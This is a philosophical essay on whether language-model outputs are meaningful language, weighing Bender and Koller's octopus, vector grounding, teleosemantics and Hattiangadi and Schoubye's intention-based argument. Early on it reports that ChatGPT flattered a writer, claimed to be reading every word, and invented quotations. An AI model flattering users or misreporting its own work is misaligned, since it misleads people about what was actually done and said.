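# Linguistic and Mental Theories of Meaning for the Output of Language Models

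## Stating the question about a language model's words

A language model is a computer system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people read their output as they would read any other text. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether people are right to do so. Some hold that the output is meaningful language, while others hold that it only resembles meaningful language and that readers supply whatever meaning they find in it. The disagreement is partly about the machines, but it is at least as much about the older question of what gives any word its meaning.

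Suppose a user asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to name the capital of Spain, and Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, borrow this example from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. It raises several questions that are easy to confuse. Is the string an English sentence with its ordinary meaning, and therefore true? Does Claude mean anything by it, as a teacher would when saying the same sentence to a class? Does Claude understand it? Does Claude have a mind at all? Answering yes to the first question does not obviously commit us to answering yes to any of the others.

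The question here is whether the texts that language models generate are instances of meaningful language use. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, calls this the meaningful usage question. Grindrod sets aside intelligence, sentience and consciousness, as well as more closely related questions, such as whether a model asserts or promises anything and whether its output can imply more than the words state.

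When people criticize chatbots, they ordinarily assume that the output has meaning. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Its output included lavish praise, an assurance that it was reading every word, and quotations that did not appear in the essay they were attributed to. Stone and Stojnić observe that anyone who calls these outputs false has already treated them as meaningful, since a string without meaning cannot be false. A sceptic can instead say that ChatGPT produced text that readers are prone to take as a false report. This rewording is consistent, so the example does not prove the sceptic wrong, but it does show that denying meaning makes the criticism clumsier to state.

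### The ant and the parrot

An ant crawling across a beach happens to leave a track in the shape of the sentence "Nero played while Rome burned". Nobody would say that the ant has used the sentence. The case goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, the ant accidentally draws Winston Churchill instead, and the case illustrates Putnam's "causal constraint", the principle that a term refers to an object only if an appropriate causal connection links them. The other standard contrast is a parrot trained by its owner to reproduce the sounds of the sentence, which also seems not to have used it.

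The shape of a string of letters, then, is not enough to make its use meaningful. It is not even enough to determine which word the string is, because g-i-f-t spells a word for a present in English and a word for poison in German.

The ant and the parrot fall short in different ways. The ant's track is a coincidence, since no fact about the English word "Nero" helps to explain it. The parrot makes its noise because people made that noise before it, so it has a causal link to English and must lack something else. A language model is unlike the ant because its output depends on an enormous record of human usage. Anyone who argues that this output is meaningful therefore has to show that the model differs from the parrot in a way that matters for meaning.

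### Two kinds of theory, and two jobs

Semantics assigns meanings to expressions, such as the city of Madrid to the word "Madrid". A metasemantics is a theory of why something has the meaning it has, such as why "Madrid" stands for that city rather than Lisbon. Grindrod distinguishes two kinds. A mental metasemantics explains how thoughts, perceptions and other inner states come to be about things, such as how a memory comes to be about a particular street in Madrid. A linguistic metasemantics explains how the words and sentences of a public language, and people's uses of them, come to have their meanings.

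Philosophers writing about language models mostly turned first to mental theories of meaning, because those theories had received more attention in recent decades and artificial intelligence looks like a topic about minds. Grindrod argues for linguistic theories instead, because chatbots interact with people through language, and theories of language explain what ordinary language users do. However, many philosophers think that words get their meaning from thoughts. If each use of a word must get its meaning from its user's thoughts, a linguistic theory still depends on a mental one.

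A linguistic metasemantics must account for both standing meaning, which an expression has in a language apart from any one use, and the meaning of occurrences, which are particular spoken or written instances. "I am hungry" has one standing meaning in English, but it concerns a different person each time a different person says it. No one doubts that the English sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has a standing meaning, and would have one even if no machine had ever printed it. The dispute is about whether Claude's occurrence is a use of that sentence. An argument that accounts only for standing meaning can't settle this, since the sentence about Nero also has a standing meaning, and that doesn't show that the ant used it.

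Three more terms recur throughout the debate.

- *Reference* is the relation between a word and the thing or kind in the world that it stands for. Someone who remarks that Madrid is hot in August refers to a city, whether or not she could find it on a map.
- *Speaker meaning* is what a speaker intends to get across, which may differ from what the words mean. In an example from Stone and Stojnić, a doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The doctor has one patient in mind, but two patients have swapped rooms, and the doctor's watch has stopped. A nurse who treats the wrong patient at the wrong time can fairly claim to have followed the instructions.
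- *Externalism* is the view that meaning depends partly on facts outside the user. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, gives the case of a man called James. He bears the name because someone once gave it to him and the people around him picked it up, and not because he fits some description of a James.

If externalism is true, nobody can settle the meaningful usage question just by looking inside a model, because the answer may depend partly on the model's history and surroundings. The model's internal workings still matter, and sceptics usually start with them.

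### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network: a long series of calculations whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers, the weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how it handles text. The model works on tokens, units that may be whole words or parts of words. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. As the vector passes through the layers of the network, the model revises it in the light of the surrounding text, so that in "The student chose the class because it was easy" the vector for "it" can come to carry information about "class". From these contextual vectors the model computes

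P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each candidate for the next token, given everything before it. After "To be or not to", the token "be" should score high. To generate text, the system appends a probable token and runs the calculation again on the longer string.

Developers train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the text of a corpus, often trillions of words long, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors in its predictions. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably. In post-training, they train it further on sample prompts with suitable responses, and then on human rankings of its own responses. A chatbot is a model that has gone through both stages. Many current systems also process images and run inside a program that lets them use tools and returns the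 results.

No engineer writes into the network what "Madrid" stands for. In older text-generating programs, such as those that turn the results of a weather simulation into a written forecast, engineers decided which words express which data, and the forecast plausibly gets its meaning from those decisions. Stone and Stojnić point out that no designer makes such decisions for a chatbot's sentences, so the meaning of those sentences can't be explained this way.

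### The argument from form

The best-known sceptical argument, in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), concerns what a model can learn from pretraining. Bender and Koller use "form" for any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation *M* between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey. A language such as English also has a relation *C* between expressions and their standing meanings. Both relations connect language to something outside it, and they argue that a model with only form to learn from does not receive enough signal to learn either.

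Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place, and it handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can still reply plausibly with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer similar messages that way. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus cannot connect the words to sticks or bears and has nothing useful to send. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model of the time, it produced "You're not going to get away with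 this!"

This forecast about behaviour has not held up. Millière and Buckner report that leading models have matched or exceeded human performance on tests of graduate-level science and advanced mathematics. Such models could easily answer a question about sticks and a bear. Current systems are also less isolated than the octopus. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, note that a system that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback from the world on its use of "delete". They add that this feedback arrives mostly as text and changes the model's weights only if developers use the record of the interaction for further training.

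The argument in principle needs a separate reply, because it concerns what a model can learn from form, not how well it performs. Grindrod answers that a statistical analysis can recover variables that nobody wrote into the data. In one early model trained on plain text, the step from the vector for "man" to the vector for "woman" had roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen", although no label in the text marked any of these words as masculine or feminine. Millière and Buckner call the inference from "developers pretrained it to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens" the "redescription fallacy". These replies seem right, and they show that a model can learn a good deal from text about how words relate to one another. But they leave open how anything in the model could relate to Madrid itself, a difficulty that philosophers now call the vector grounding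 problem.

A different gap in the argument matters more for a linguistic account. If the octopus learned no meanings, then it does not understand its messages, but it takes a further premise to conclude that the messages have no meaning. Bender and Koller do draw something like that conclusion, since they hold that the octopus's utterances do not make sense and that A merely makes sense of them. Yet they also describe A as using the conventional meaning that English associates with those utterances. If English already provides a meaning, we can ask what is required for the octopus's message to count as English, and whether the octopus must understand it. Bender and Koller could answer that English attaches its meanings to forms and that the octopus has merely reproduced a form, as the parrot does, but then the argument would no longer be about training data.

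### How opinion divides now

Søgaard sorts the literature with a distinction between inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), and referential semantics, which concerns relations between text and the world. Five positions have defenders:

- Language models have syntax and no semantics. Søgaard places Bender and Koller here.
- They have inferential semantics only.
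- They have both, and reference comes from inside, because the relations among a model's vectors mirror relations among things closely enough to map one onto the other.
- They have both, and reference comes from outside, through the model's place in a chain of communication that leads back to the things people named.
- They have inferential semantics, and only chatbots gain reference, because only chatbots learn from human feedback.

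Søgaard favours a sixth view, on which both base models and chatbots have both kinds of semantics, with internal and external sources of reference. He argues against the view that privileges chatbots by imagining post-training that changes no weights because the base model already did well. On that view, two numerically identical models would differ in whether they have reference, which he finds absurd. An externalist need not find it absurd, since history alone can make such a difference, as it does when a perfect forgery of a banknote is worthless and the real one is not.

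Søgaard's map uses "having semantics" to cover outputs with content, internal states with content, and understanding, so it has no clear place for the view that a model's words refer even though the model understands nothing. The poll that van Duijn and colleagues cite when they call the field "deeply divided" has a similar limitation. In 2022, about half of the language-technology researchers who took part thought that text alone could be enough for a model to gain some real understanding of language. Their answers don't show whether they think the strings a model produces have meaning.

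Much of the disagreement comes from different theories of meaning. The 2026 overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* ties the comparison with parrots to a view of meaning that requires reference and a speaker's intentions; someone who thinks a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words can reject the comparison from the start. Recent sceptics have therefore shifted their focus from training data to intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intentions and that language models cannot plausibly have them. Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots probably lack such intentions but deny that meaning requires them.

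### What a linguistic account must show

A linguistic account must explain in several steps how Claude's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" can be a meaningful and true sentence, and most of these steps depend on earlier ones.

1. Establish what theories of mental content imply about the model. If they grant it contentful states, the linguistic account offers a second route to meaning; if they do not, it may be the only route.
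2. Answer the objection that an occurrence has meaning only when a speaker's communicative intention stands behind it.
3. Show that the output consists of English words, and not of shapes that match English words.
4. Connect those words to the world, so that "Madrid" in the output refers to Madrid, by tracing a chain of earlier uses.
5. Explain what in a community's practice with names, or in the functions that keep words in circulation, makes the model's uses count when the parrot's do not.
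6. Settle which meaning an occurrence has when the form allows several, as with "bank", or when it depends on the situation, as with "that".
7. Cope with hard cases, such as a name that the model itself introduces.
8. Say what follows about the system, and in particular whether meaningful words are any evidence of understanding or belief.

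## Checking the verdict of theories of mental content

If a language model had inner states that were about Birmingham, its sentences about Birmingham might get their meaning from those states, as many philosophers think a person's sentences get theirs from thoughts. The problem of how a model could have such states is called the vector grounding problem. It comes from a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 about older computer programs, which work on symbols. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to other entries, so the learner never connects the words to real things such as dogs or rivers. A language model works on vectors rather than symbols, but if it learns only from text, it seems to be no better off than the learner.

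Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make the most detailed case that models can get out of this position. They first separate five things called grounding. A vector for "dog" might connect to dogs, to stored images of dogs, to the vectors for "pet" and "furry", to an understanding that two speakers reach in conversation, or to a database of facts about dogs. Only the first connection, which they call referential grounding, directly links the vector to what it is about. Tying a word-vector to an image-vector raises the question of what makes the image-vector about dogs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts this step but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

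Coelho Mollo and Millière also keep their conclusion modest. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges, but nobody thinks they understand edges. A model could likewise have states with content and still have no mind.

### Two conditions and a frog

Most current theories of mental content use some version of two conditions. The first is a causal-informational link. A state carries information about a thing when the thing regularly helps to cause it, as fire causes smoke, and the system must use that information. The second is a selected function, which means that the state arose or persisted because carrying the information was useful. Theories that include this second condition are called teleosemantic. They explain meaning by what selection favoured a state or sign for doing. The selection may be natural selection or a learning process within an individual's life.

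The frog example shows why the first condition needs the second. A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark crosses its field of view, usually a fly but sometimes a speck of dirt. If we go by causal links alone, the frog's visual state carries information about small dark things, whether flies or dirt, and we have no reason to call the snap at the dirt a mistake. The frog's history gives us a reason. Frogs have this mechanism because it got flies into the stomachs of earlier frogs, and swallowing dirt did not help them. The mechanism's function is therefore to catch flies, and a frog that snaps at dirt has misrepresented it as a fly.

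Having a function is not enough to make something a representation, since a heart has the function of pumping blood and represents nothing. Grindrod takes a further requirement from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a leading defender of teleosemantics, that the state must perform its function by corresponding to something outside the system. The frog's state gets the frog fed only if there is a fly where the state indicates one. The next question is whether anything in a language model meets this requirement.

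### Applying the conditions to "Birmingham"

Suppose ChatGPT outputs "Birmingham" in a sentence about the English city. People who had lived in the city or read about it wrote about it. Some of their text went into the training corpus and affected the model's weights, on which the contextual vector for "Birmingham" depends. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a chain like this satisfies the first condition. The chain is indirect, but so are many of the chains that connect us to what we talk and think about. Most people who can talk about enriched uranium have never been near any, and Grindrod adds that we can think about Aristotle although only texts and testimony connect us to him. Unlike a model that learns only from text, however, a person also has some direct links to the world through perception.

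This condition is the easier one to meet, because every effect carries information about its causes. The vector for "Birmingham" carries information about the city, what people write about the city, and which words tend to appear near its name. As with the frog, we can determine which of these the vector represents, if it represents anything, only from the history of selection.

Pretraining seems to be the wrong kind of history to give a model functions that involve the world, because it rewards matching the text whether or not the text is true. If everyone who contributed to a corpus believed that Birmingham was on the coast, a model that learned to write "the port of Birmingham" would predict the corpus better than one that correctly put the city inland, and the training algorithm would push the weights towards the error. In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued from this sort of consideration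 that predicting which words are probable given others is a task within language, so it gives a model no function that involves the world. Butlin has since modified this view, but Grindrod defends the argument, adding that a model could learn to predict text in a language whose words stood for nothing.

The argument is strong for the task the system's designers set, but a system can acquire further functions if performing that task well requires them. Coelho Mollo and Millière's case depends on this possibility and on training after pretraining.

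### What training can select for

They posted the first version of their paper in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. It named three possible sources of functions that involve the world, chiefly human feedback. Suppose that the people who compare a chatbot's responses prefer accurate ones. A response that mentions the port of Birmingham then loses to one that puts the city inland, and training makes the losing response less probable. Over many such comparisons, the inner states that persist are those that help make the output true, which depends on where Birmingham is. On this argument, those states acquire the function of carrying information about the city. The model need not be reliable for this to work, just as a frog that often snaps at dirt still has a state whose function is to indicate flies.

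The other two sources were more speculative. The second was examples in a prompt. A user can give a model several colour words with the numerical codes that produce those colours on a screen, then ask for the code of another colour. The right answer depends on what the colour is like, so the examples set a standard beyond producing probable text. It is less clear that anything is selected here, because the weights stay the same and no state persists because it succeeded earlier. The third source was learning restricted domains such as games. GPT-4 could play tic-tac-toe without being taught the rules.

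The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps the argument from feedback and adds a separate argument about prediction training. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that prediction training alone can establish functions that involve the world in certain contexts. For models that learn from varied text, they think this presumably happens only in limited domains, where prediction happens to provide the right learning signal. They do not claim that every model acquires referential grounding from pretraining. Their summary for a philosophy blog says that text prediction "may sometimes be enough" and describes this as the more tentative part of the case. Grindrod, responding to the 2023 version, could treat them as broadly agreeing that prediction is insufficient, but that description no longer fits the final version.

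They reason that, because people can describe any situation in many ways, a model that memorised the descriptions would need far more capacity than one that tracked the situation and worked out the likely wording from it. Pressure to predict text efficiently can therefore become pressure to track what the text is about.

The best evidence for this comes from Othello, a board game in which players capture and flip each other's discs. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on written records of moves. They found directions in its vector space that corresponded to whether a square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's. When they changed the vectors to flip a disc, the model's predictions changed to suit the altered board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* extends the work to seven language models and concludes that they too induce the layout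 of the board. In tests of other similar models, however, researchers could extract the state of the board but found that in most of them it had no causal role in the predictions. Those models would fail the first condition, which requires that the system use the information.

Othello is also an unusually favourable case. The rules and the record of moves completely determine the position on the board, so a model can in principle compute the position from the text it is given. No text determines the location of Birmingham in this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games are special, with a fixed set of pieces and positions and strict rules about what counts as success. The evidence from games makes it credible that prediction can produce states with content about something other than words, but it gives us little reason to think that prediction has produced a state with content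 about Birmingham.

The argument from feedback more easily shows how a model could represent Birmingham itself, but it faces another objection. According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, the vectors of a model that has had only pretraining represent statistics about which words occur together, and later training redirects them towards human beliefs. In the example of the port of Birmingham, if the people judging the responses think the city is on the coast, training will favour the false answer. Human judges usually check their facts, as a defender may reply, so they mostly reward the truth. But a frog that mistakes dirt for a fly gets no meal, whereas a model still gets its reward when judges mistake a falsehood for the truth. Human feedback therefore gives weaker support than it first seems to, and the case would be better if success did not depend on anyone's opinion.

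### Whether later training is too marginal to matter

Grindrod rejects the argument from feedback on different grounds, arguing that post-training contributes too little. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, did better on a range of language tasks after pretraining alone than earlier models had done with additional training for those tasks. People could also use such base models as chatbots, if somewhat awkwardly. Grindrod says that models' impressive performance leads us to ask whether they mean anything, and that most of this performance comes from pretraining. It would therefore be odd if a "relatively marginal" procedure like post-training determined whether a model has content.

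Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this confuses how well a system performs with whether its states have content. Simple animals have states with content and do nothing very impressive with them. Similarly, a signature adds nothing to a contract's wording, but without it the contract may bind nobody. If content depends on history, a short period of the right kind of history can give a system's states content even if a much longer period of the wrong kind could not.

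This reply seems right. It has extra force against Grindrod, who uses a historical theory of this kind to deny content to base models. The oddness can't come from that theory. It seems to come from the reasonable thought that if a base model and a chatbot both produce "Birmingham is in England", either both sentences are meaningful or neither is. But one can keep that thought and accept that the two systems differ in their inner states, provided the meaning of the sentences does not depend on those states.

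Coelho Mollo and Millière accept what the historical view implies for models with identical weights. They imagine a model that goes through pretraining only and happens to end up with exactly the same weights as a fully trained chatbot. On their account, this model has only the content that its own pretraining could establish, and it lacks whatever content the chatbot gained from feedback. A model that got its weights at random, with no training, would have no content. Søgaard found such a difference between identical models absurd, but teleosemanticists accept it for the same reason they would deny that a heart formed by chance has a function.

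The premise that post-training is marginal has also become less plausible. Grindrod's evidence came from GPT-3, and Grindrod noted that a similar check on GPT-4 was not possible because OpenAI's technical report focused on a version that had already learned from human feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière now describe post-training as increasingly central to what models can do. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with tasks whose results a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests, and they train models to use tools. The reward in such training can depend on what happens when the code runs, without a human judging the result. This also weakens the objection that training aims only at human beliefs, at least for those tasks.

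Adding images or a robot body to a system does not automatically give it referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. It is trained only to get the matches right, and nothing obviously selects for states that track the world beyond that. They also discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the apple arrived, so the robot's handling of apples does not change the model's states. By contrast, newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence learn from combinations of images, language, records of movement and the robot's own bodily position. At least some of their inner states persist because they help the robot act successfully, which brings these systems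 much closer to the frog.

Even so, functions of this kind are specific. A robot that learns to pick up apples may acquire a state about apples, but this training would not give it a state about Birmingham. That would require training in which success depended on the city, such as feedback on geographical answers or rewards for finding a train that really goes there. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly limit the effect of feedback to domains in which the training stressed factual accuracy. A chatbot might then have inner states about apples and large cities but none about a minor Byzantine official, although its sentences about all of them would read alike.

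Theories of mental content therefore don't support a single verdict on language models. Grindrod's negative conclusion is plausible for a base model asked about Birmingham but too strong for current chatbots in general. Critics of the whole approach would dispute even this qualified conclusion. Cojocariu holds that organisms achieve grounding and that language does not create it. If so, no amount of further training on text would help.

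### Conceptual roles and whole minds

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists defend theories of meaning that don't require a causal link to Birmingham. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models capture important aspects of meaning because meaning arises largely from conceptual role, the way a state relates to other states. On this view, a state for "bachelor" would get its meaning largely from its connections with "unmarried" and "man", and models are very good at learning such connections from text.

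Hattiangadi and Schoubye object with the example of an AND-gate, an electronic component whose output is on only when both of its inputs are on. Its behaviour fits the logical role of "and" perfectly, but it is hard to believe that the gate means *and* by anything. One problem is that its behaviour fits more than one interpretation. The gate computes "and" if "on" stands for true, but "or" if "on" stands for false.

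The example is well chosen because logical words are the ones whose meaning conceptual role is most likely to explain fully. Defenders can answer that the gate has far too few connections to have concepts, whereas a language model has an enormous number, but they would then have to explain why the number matters. Even if this answer works for "and", it doesn't explain the meaning of "Birmingham", since a pattern of relations among words does not obviously pick out one city. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that role might suffice for logical connectives and treat them as a special case.

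Cappelen and Dever go much further. In 2025 they defended what they call the "Whole Hog" thesis, that systems such as ChatGPT are full linguistic and cognitive agents with understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They leave consciousness aside. They start from ordinary observations, such as that chatbots answer questions and make suggestions, and refuse to start from a theory of content and check its conditions one at a time, as the work on grounding does. They then argue that answering a question is evidence of knowledge, that knowledge implies belief, and that action implies intention.

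If Cappelen and Dever are right, there is little doubt that the output has meaning. But their thesis does little to settle the question for a sceptic who thinks that ChatGPT produces meaningless strings, because the sceptic will reject the first step, that ChatGPT answers questions, except in the loose sense in which a vending machine takes orders. Cappelen and Dever do defend their observations against the charge that these observations are metaphor or pretence, but the rest of their argument depends on that defence.

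Other philosophers argue more cautiously that language models have minds. They ask whether a model's inner states carry information, cause its behaviour, mirror the structure of what they represent and have the right history. They ask separately whether the model has stable dispositions to act. Meeting the first four conditions would show that the model has representations. Showing that it has beliefs and desires would take more, unless interpretationists are right that a system has beliefs whenever ascribing them makes good sense of its behaviour.

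### The reason for turning to theories of language

Linguistic theories are preferable here because they are theories of what an ordinary language user is. We want to know whether a chatbot belongs with such users or with the parrot, and a theory of how a frog represents flies was not made to answer that. This reason would hold even if the mental theories were not in this unsettled state. Grindrod warns against going through metasemantic theories until one fits, so the hope of a clearer or more welcome result is not a good reason to choose a linguistic theory.

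Grindrod's supporting remark that language models obviously process only linguistic information is out of date, since many current systems also process images or control robots. The reason it supported still holds, because the dispute is about the meaning of a piece of text. If a robot tells its owner that Birmingham is inland, we can ask what the English sentence means as well as asking about the robot's inner states.

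These questions can have different answers even for people. Someone who is thinking of Birmingham and absent-mindedly types "Manchester" has typed the name of Manchester. The thought had content, but it did not determine what the typed word refers to. To explain what the word refers to, we need an account of how "Manchester" comes to name one city and how the typist came to use it.

The gap between mental content and word meaning could be wider for a language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that if models have contentful states, the contents may be partly or wholly alien, because models have such unusual histories and standards of success. A model might track features that help with prediction or reward but match no human concept. Suppose the state behind its use of "Birmingham" were like that. If the word took its meaning from that state alone, a chatbot's "Birmingham is inland"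 would be about something English has no name for, and a traveller who used it to plan a journey would have misread it. If the word is instead an ordinary use of the English name, the sentence is about Birmingham, and the traveller has read it correctly.

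## Answering the objection that meaning needs a speaker's intentions

The person who types "Manchester" while thinking of Birmingham still intends to write to somebody in English. A sceptic can say that the string is a use of an English name only because of this intention, and that a chatbot has nothing equivalent. If the sceptic is right, a linguistic metasemantics depends on a mental one. It would explain a chatbot's words only if the chatbot had the right states of mind, and we would again have to answer the unsettled questions about vectors and frogs.

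### Grice's reduction

The idea that meaning rests on intention comes mainly from Paul Grice's 1957 article "Meaning". Grice begins by distinguishing two kinds of meaning. Spots on the skin mean measles only if the patient has measles, but three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has miscounted. Grice calls the second kind non-natural, and it includes the meaning of words.

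What does a person have to do to mean something in this way? Trying to make someone believe it is not enough. A man who leaves B's handkerchief at the scene of a murder, so that the detective will suspect B, has not meant by the handkerchief that B is the murderer. Acting openly is not enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and makes no secret of it, but the head would convince her whatever she thought about his aims. The conductor's passengers, by contrast, believe that the bus is full partly because they recognise that the conductor wants them to believe it. Grice's proposal is roughly this:

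A person means something by an utterance if and only if they intend it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of this intention.

Philosophers now call an intention of this kind a communicative intention. Grice uses it to explain speaker meaning, which he then uses to explain sentence meaning. An occurrence means something, roughly, when somebody means something by it, and an expression has its standing meaning because of what people in general intend to bring about by using it. This order of explanation is controversial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* sketches two alternatives, one starting from the functions of expressions and the other from the social norms of language.

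Grice also noticed a case that fits the proposal badly. When a traffic light turns red, the change means that the traffic must stop, but it would be odd to say that anybody, such as the city authorities, meant this by that particular change. Grice still thought that somebody's intentions were involved somehow. A chatbot's output also comes from an automatic process that people have set up, so it matters whether people must have had these intentions when the practice began or the producer of each occurrence must have them.

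### Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require attitudes in the producer. Their argument is short:

1. A language model's output has literal meaning only if the model has communicative intentions and certain other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.
3. Therefore their output has no literal meaning.

Some of their support for the requirement comes from ambiguous words and pronouns, where a speaker's intention seems to select one meaning out of several. A critic could accept this and reply that a word with only one meaning needs no selecting. They therefore add a more general argument, which applies to every expression:

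- A string of letters or sounds means nothing by itself, and people could interpret any set of strings in infinitely many ways.
- Conventions give the strings of a public language their standing meanings, and these conventions are arbitrary. "Awful" and "bully" have changed their meanings over time, and "boot" can name the storage space of a car in Britain but not in Canada.
- A language is useful for communication only if speakers and hearers reliably converge on the same interpretation.
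- When someone says "There is something in the boot", it takes the speaker's intention to determine which variety of English, and so which set of conventions, governs the sentence.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a speaker must "latch on to" one particular set of conventions. This requires some beliefs about what the expression means in the language and how others are likely to take it, as well as a desire or intention to express something with it. They don't think intention is enough on its own. Someone talking to Canadians in Toronto can't use "boot" for part of a car, because the speaker has no reason to expect the audience to understand.

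The argument is persuasive until its last step. Something must determine that a string belongs to English and not to one of the countless other possible languages that contain it. But the attitudes of whoever produced the string needn't determine this, since its history or surroundings might do so instead. The Toronto example suggests that surroundings partly determine which language a string belongs to.

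### Implicit attitudes

The requirement may also seem too intellectually demanding. Small children use words well without the concept of a convention, and few adults could state the conventions they follow. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the attitudes need only be implicit. An explicit belief consists of concepts, has a proposition as its content, and can be put into words. An implicit attitude encodes information in another way and may show only in behaviour.

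On this account, an implicit belief is something like a working model of its subject. Its inner units correspond to the things the belief is about, and the properties of the units vary systematically with the properties of those things. A speaker's implicit beliefs about English are a system of concepts that match the expressions she understands. Someone who knows both meanings of "bat", for example, has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. An implicit intention is a connection from an inner representation to behaviour. If a speaker's thought that an animal is stuck in the window leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention to communicate that thought is the role it plays in producing the sentence, and no further mental act is needed.

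Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for denying even these attitudes to language models, and the reasons differ in strength.

One reason concerns tokens, which an algorithm chooses for efficiency, often by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging sequences that frequently occur together. A vocabulary built from English text will probably include "ee" and "ea" but not "aa". Because tokens don't correspond to meaningful units, Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that the model loses the information about which pieces of text carry meaning. But a model can recover information that its input does not mark. People do the same when they pick out words in speech, which reaches them without gaps between the words.

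They also say that "bat" gets the same vector whether it means an animal or a piece of equipment. This is true of the token's input vector but not of its contextual vectors. Stone and Stojnić report strong evidence that language models use contextual vectors to distinguish fine-grained senses of words, so this reason fails for current models.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a network has no way of registering that its vectors stand for language, because the same type of network can learn from images, proteins or brain scans. This seems to confuse the type of network with a particular trained model. Paper can carry maps or music, but that tells us little about what is on a given sheet. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a system trained to predict tokens could at most have implicit beliefs about tokens and an implicit intention to predict them. This inference repeats the redescription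 fallacy, and it is even weaker for models later trained with rewards for correct answers or completed tasks.

Their comparison with how people answer questions is more troubling. Suppose someone asks a New Yorker how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She interprets the question, remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that the university is nearby, and then puts this into words. She could have phrased the answer differently, but all the phrasings she chooses among express the same content. A language model instead picks one token at a time from many candidates, usually with some randomness. The candidates have no shared content, and different runs can produce inconsistent directions. On this picture, the model never determines what to say before it starts producing text.

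The randomness can't settle the matter, because an engineer can turn it off and nobody thinks that would give the model the missing intention. The issue is whether anything in the model plays the role of the New Yorker's thought about the route. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the model has no memories about Jackson Heights to consult, only stored information about sequences of tokens, but those who think models have contentful inner states deny this.

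Their second premise therefore depends on the verdict about mental content, which is mixed. It also gets harder to defend as the required attitudes get less demanding. If an implicit intention is only a connection from an inner representation to output, a state that represents Madrid and leads the model to produce "Madrid" would seem to come close to one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a standard that a three-year-old can meet but no language model can, and their reasons don't show that one exists.

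### Three propositions that can't all be true

One could hope to defeat the argument at this point by claiming that models do have the necessary intentions. Stone and Stojnić advise against this. They give their own reasons for doubting that chatbots have communicative intentions in Grice's sense:

- Training optimises a chatbot for the score that a reward model assigns to its texts. Nothing guarantees that texts expressing one particular proposition will consistently score higher than others. A reward model might simply favour the word "yes". Asked whether the capital is Madrid or Seville by a user who suspects Seville, the chatbot might then output "Yes, it's Madrid".
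- On influential theories of rational agency, to intend something is to commit oneself to it, and the commitment limits what one goes on to consider. It is unclear that choosing high-scoring text involves any commitment to an outcome.
- The scores reflect the combined preferences of paid raters, not the state of mind of the person now using the chatbot. A communicative intention is aimed at a change in the audience's mind, and the change has to come about through recognition of the intention.

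Stone and Stojnić doubt that writing out steps of reasoning before answering, as newer systems do, supplies the missing thought about the route, because the same kind of reward still guides the choice of the final text. But their reasons concern full communicative intentions, and are weaker as reasons to deny implicit ones.

They set out the resulting problem as three propositions:

1. Chatbot talk is meaningful.
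2. Chatbots must have communicative intentions for their utterances to be meaningful.
3. Because of how they work, chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

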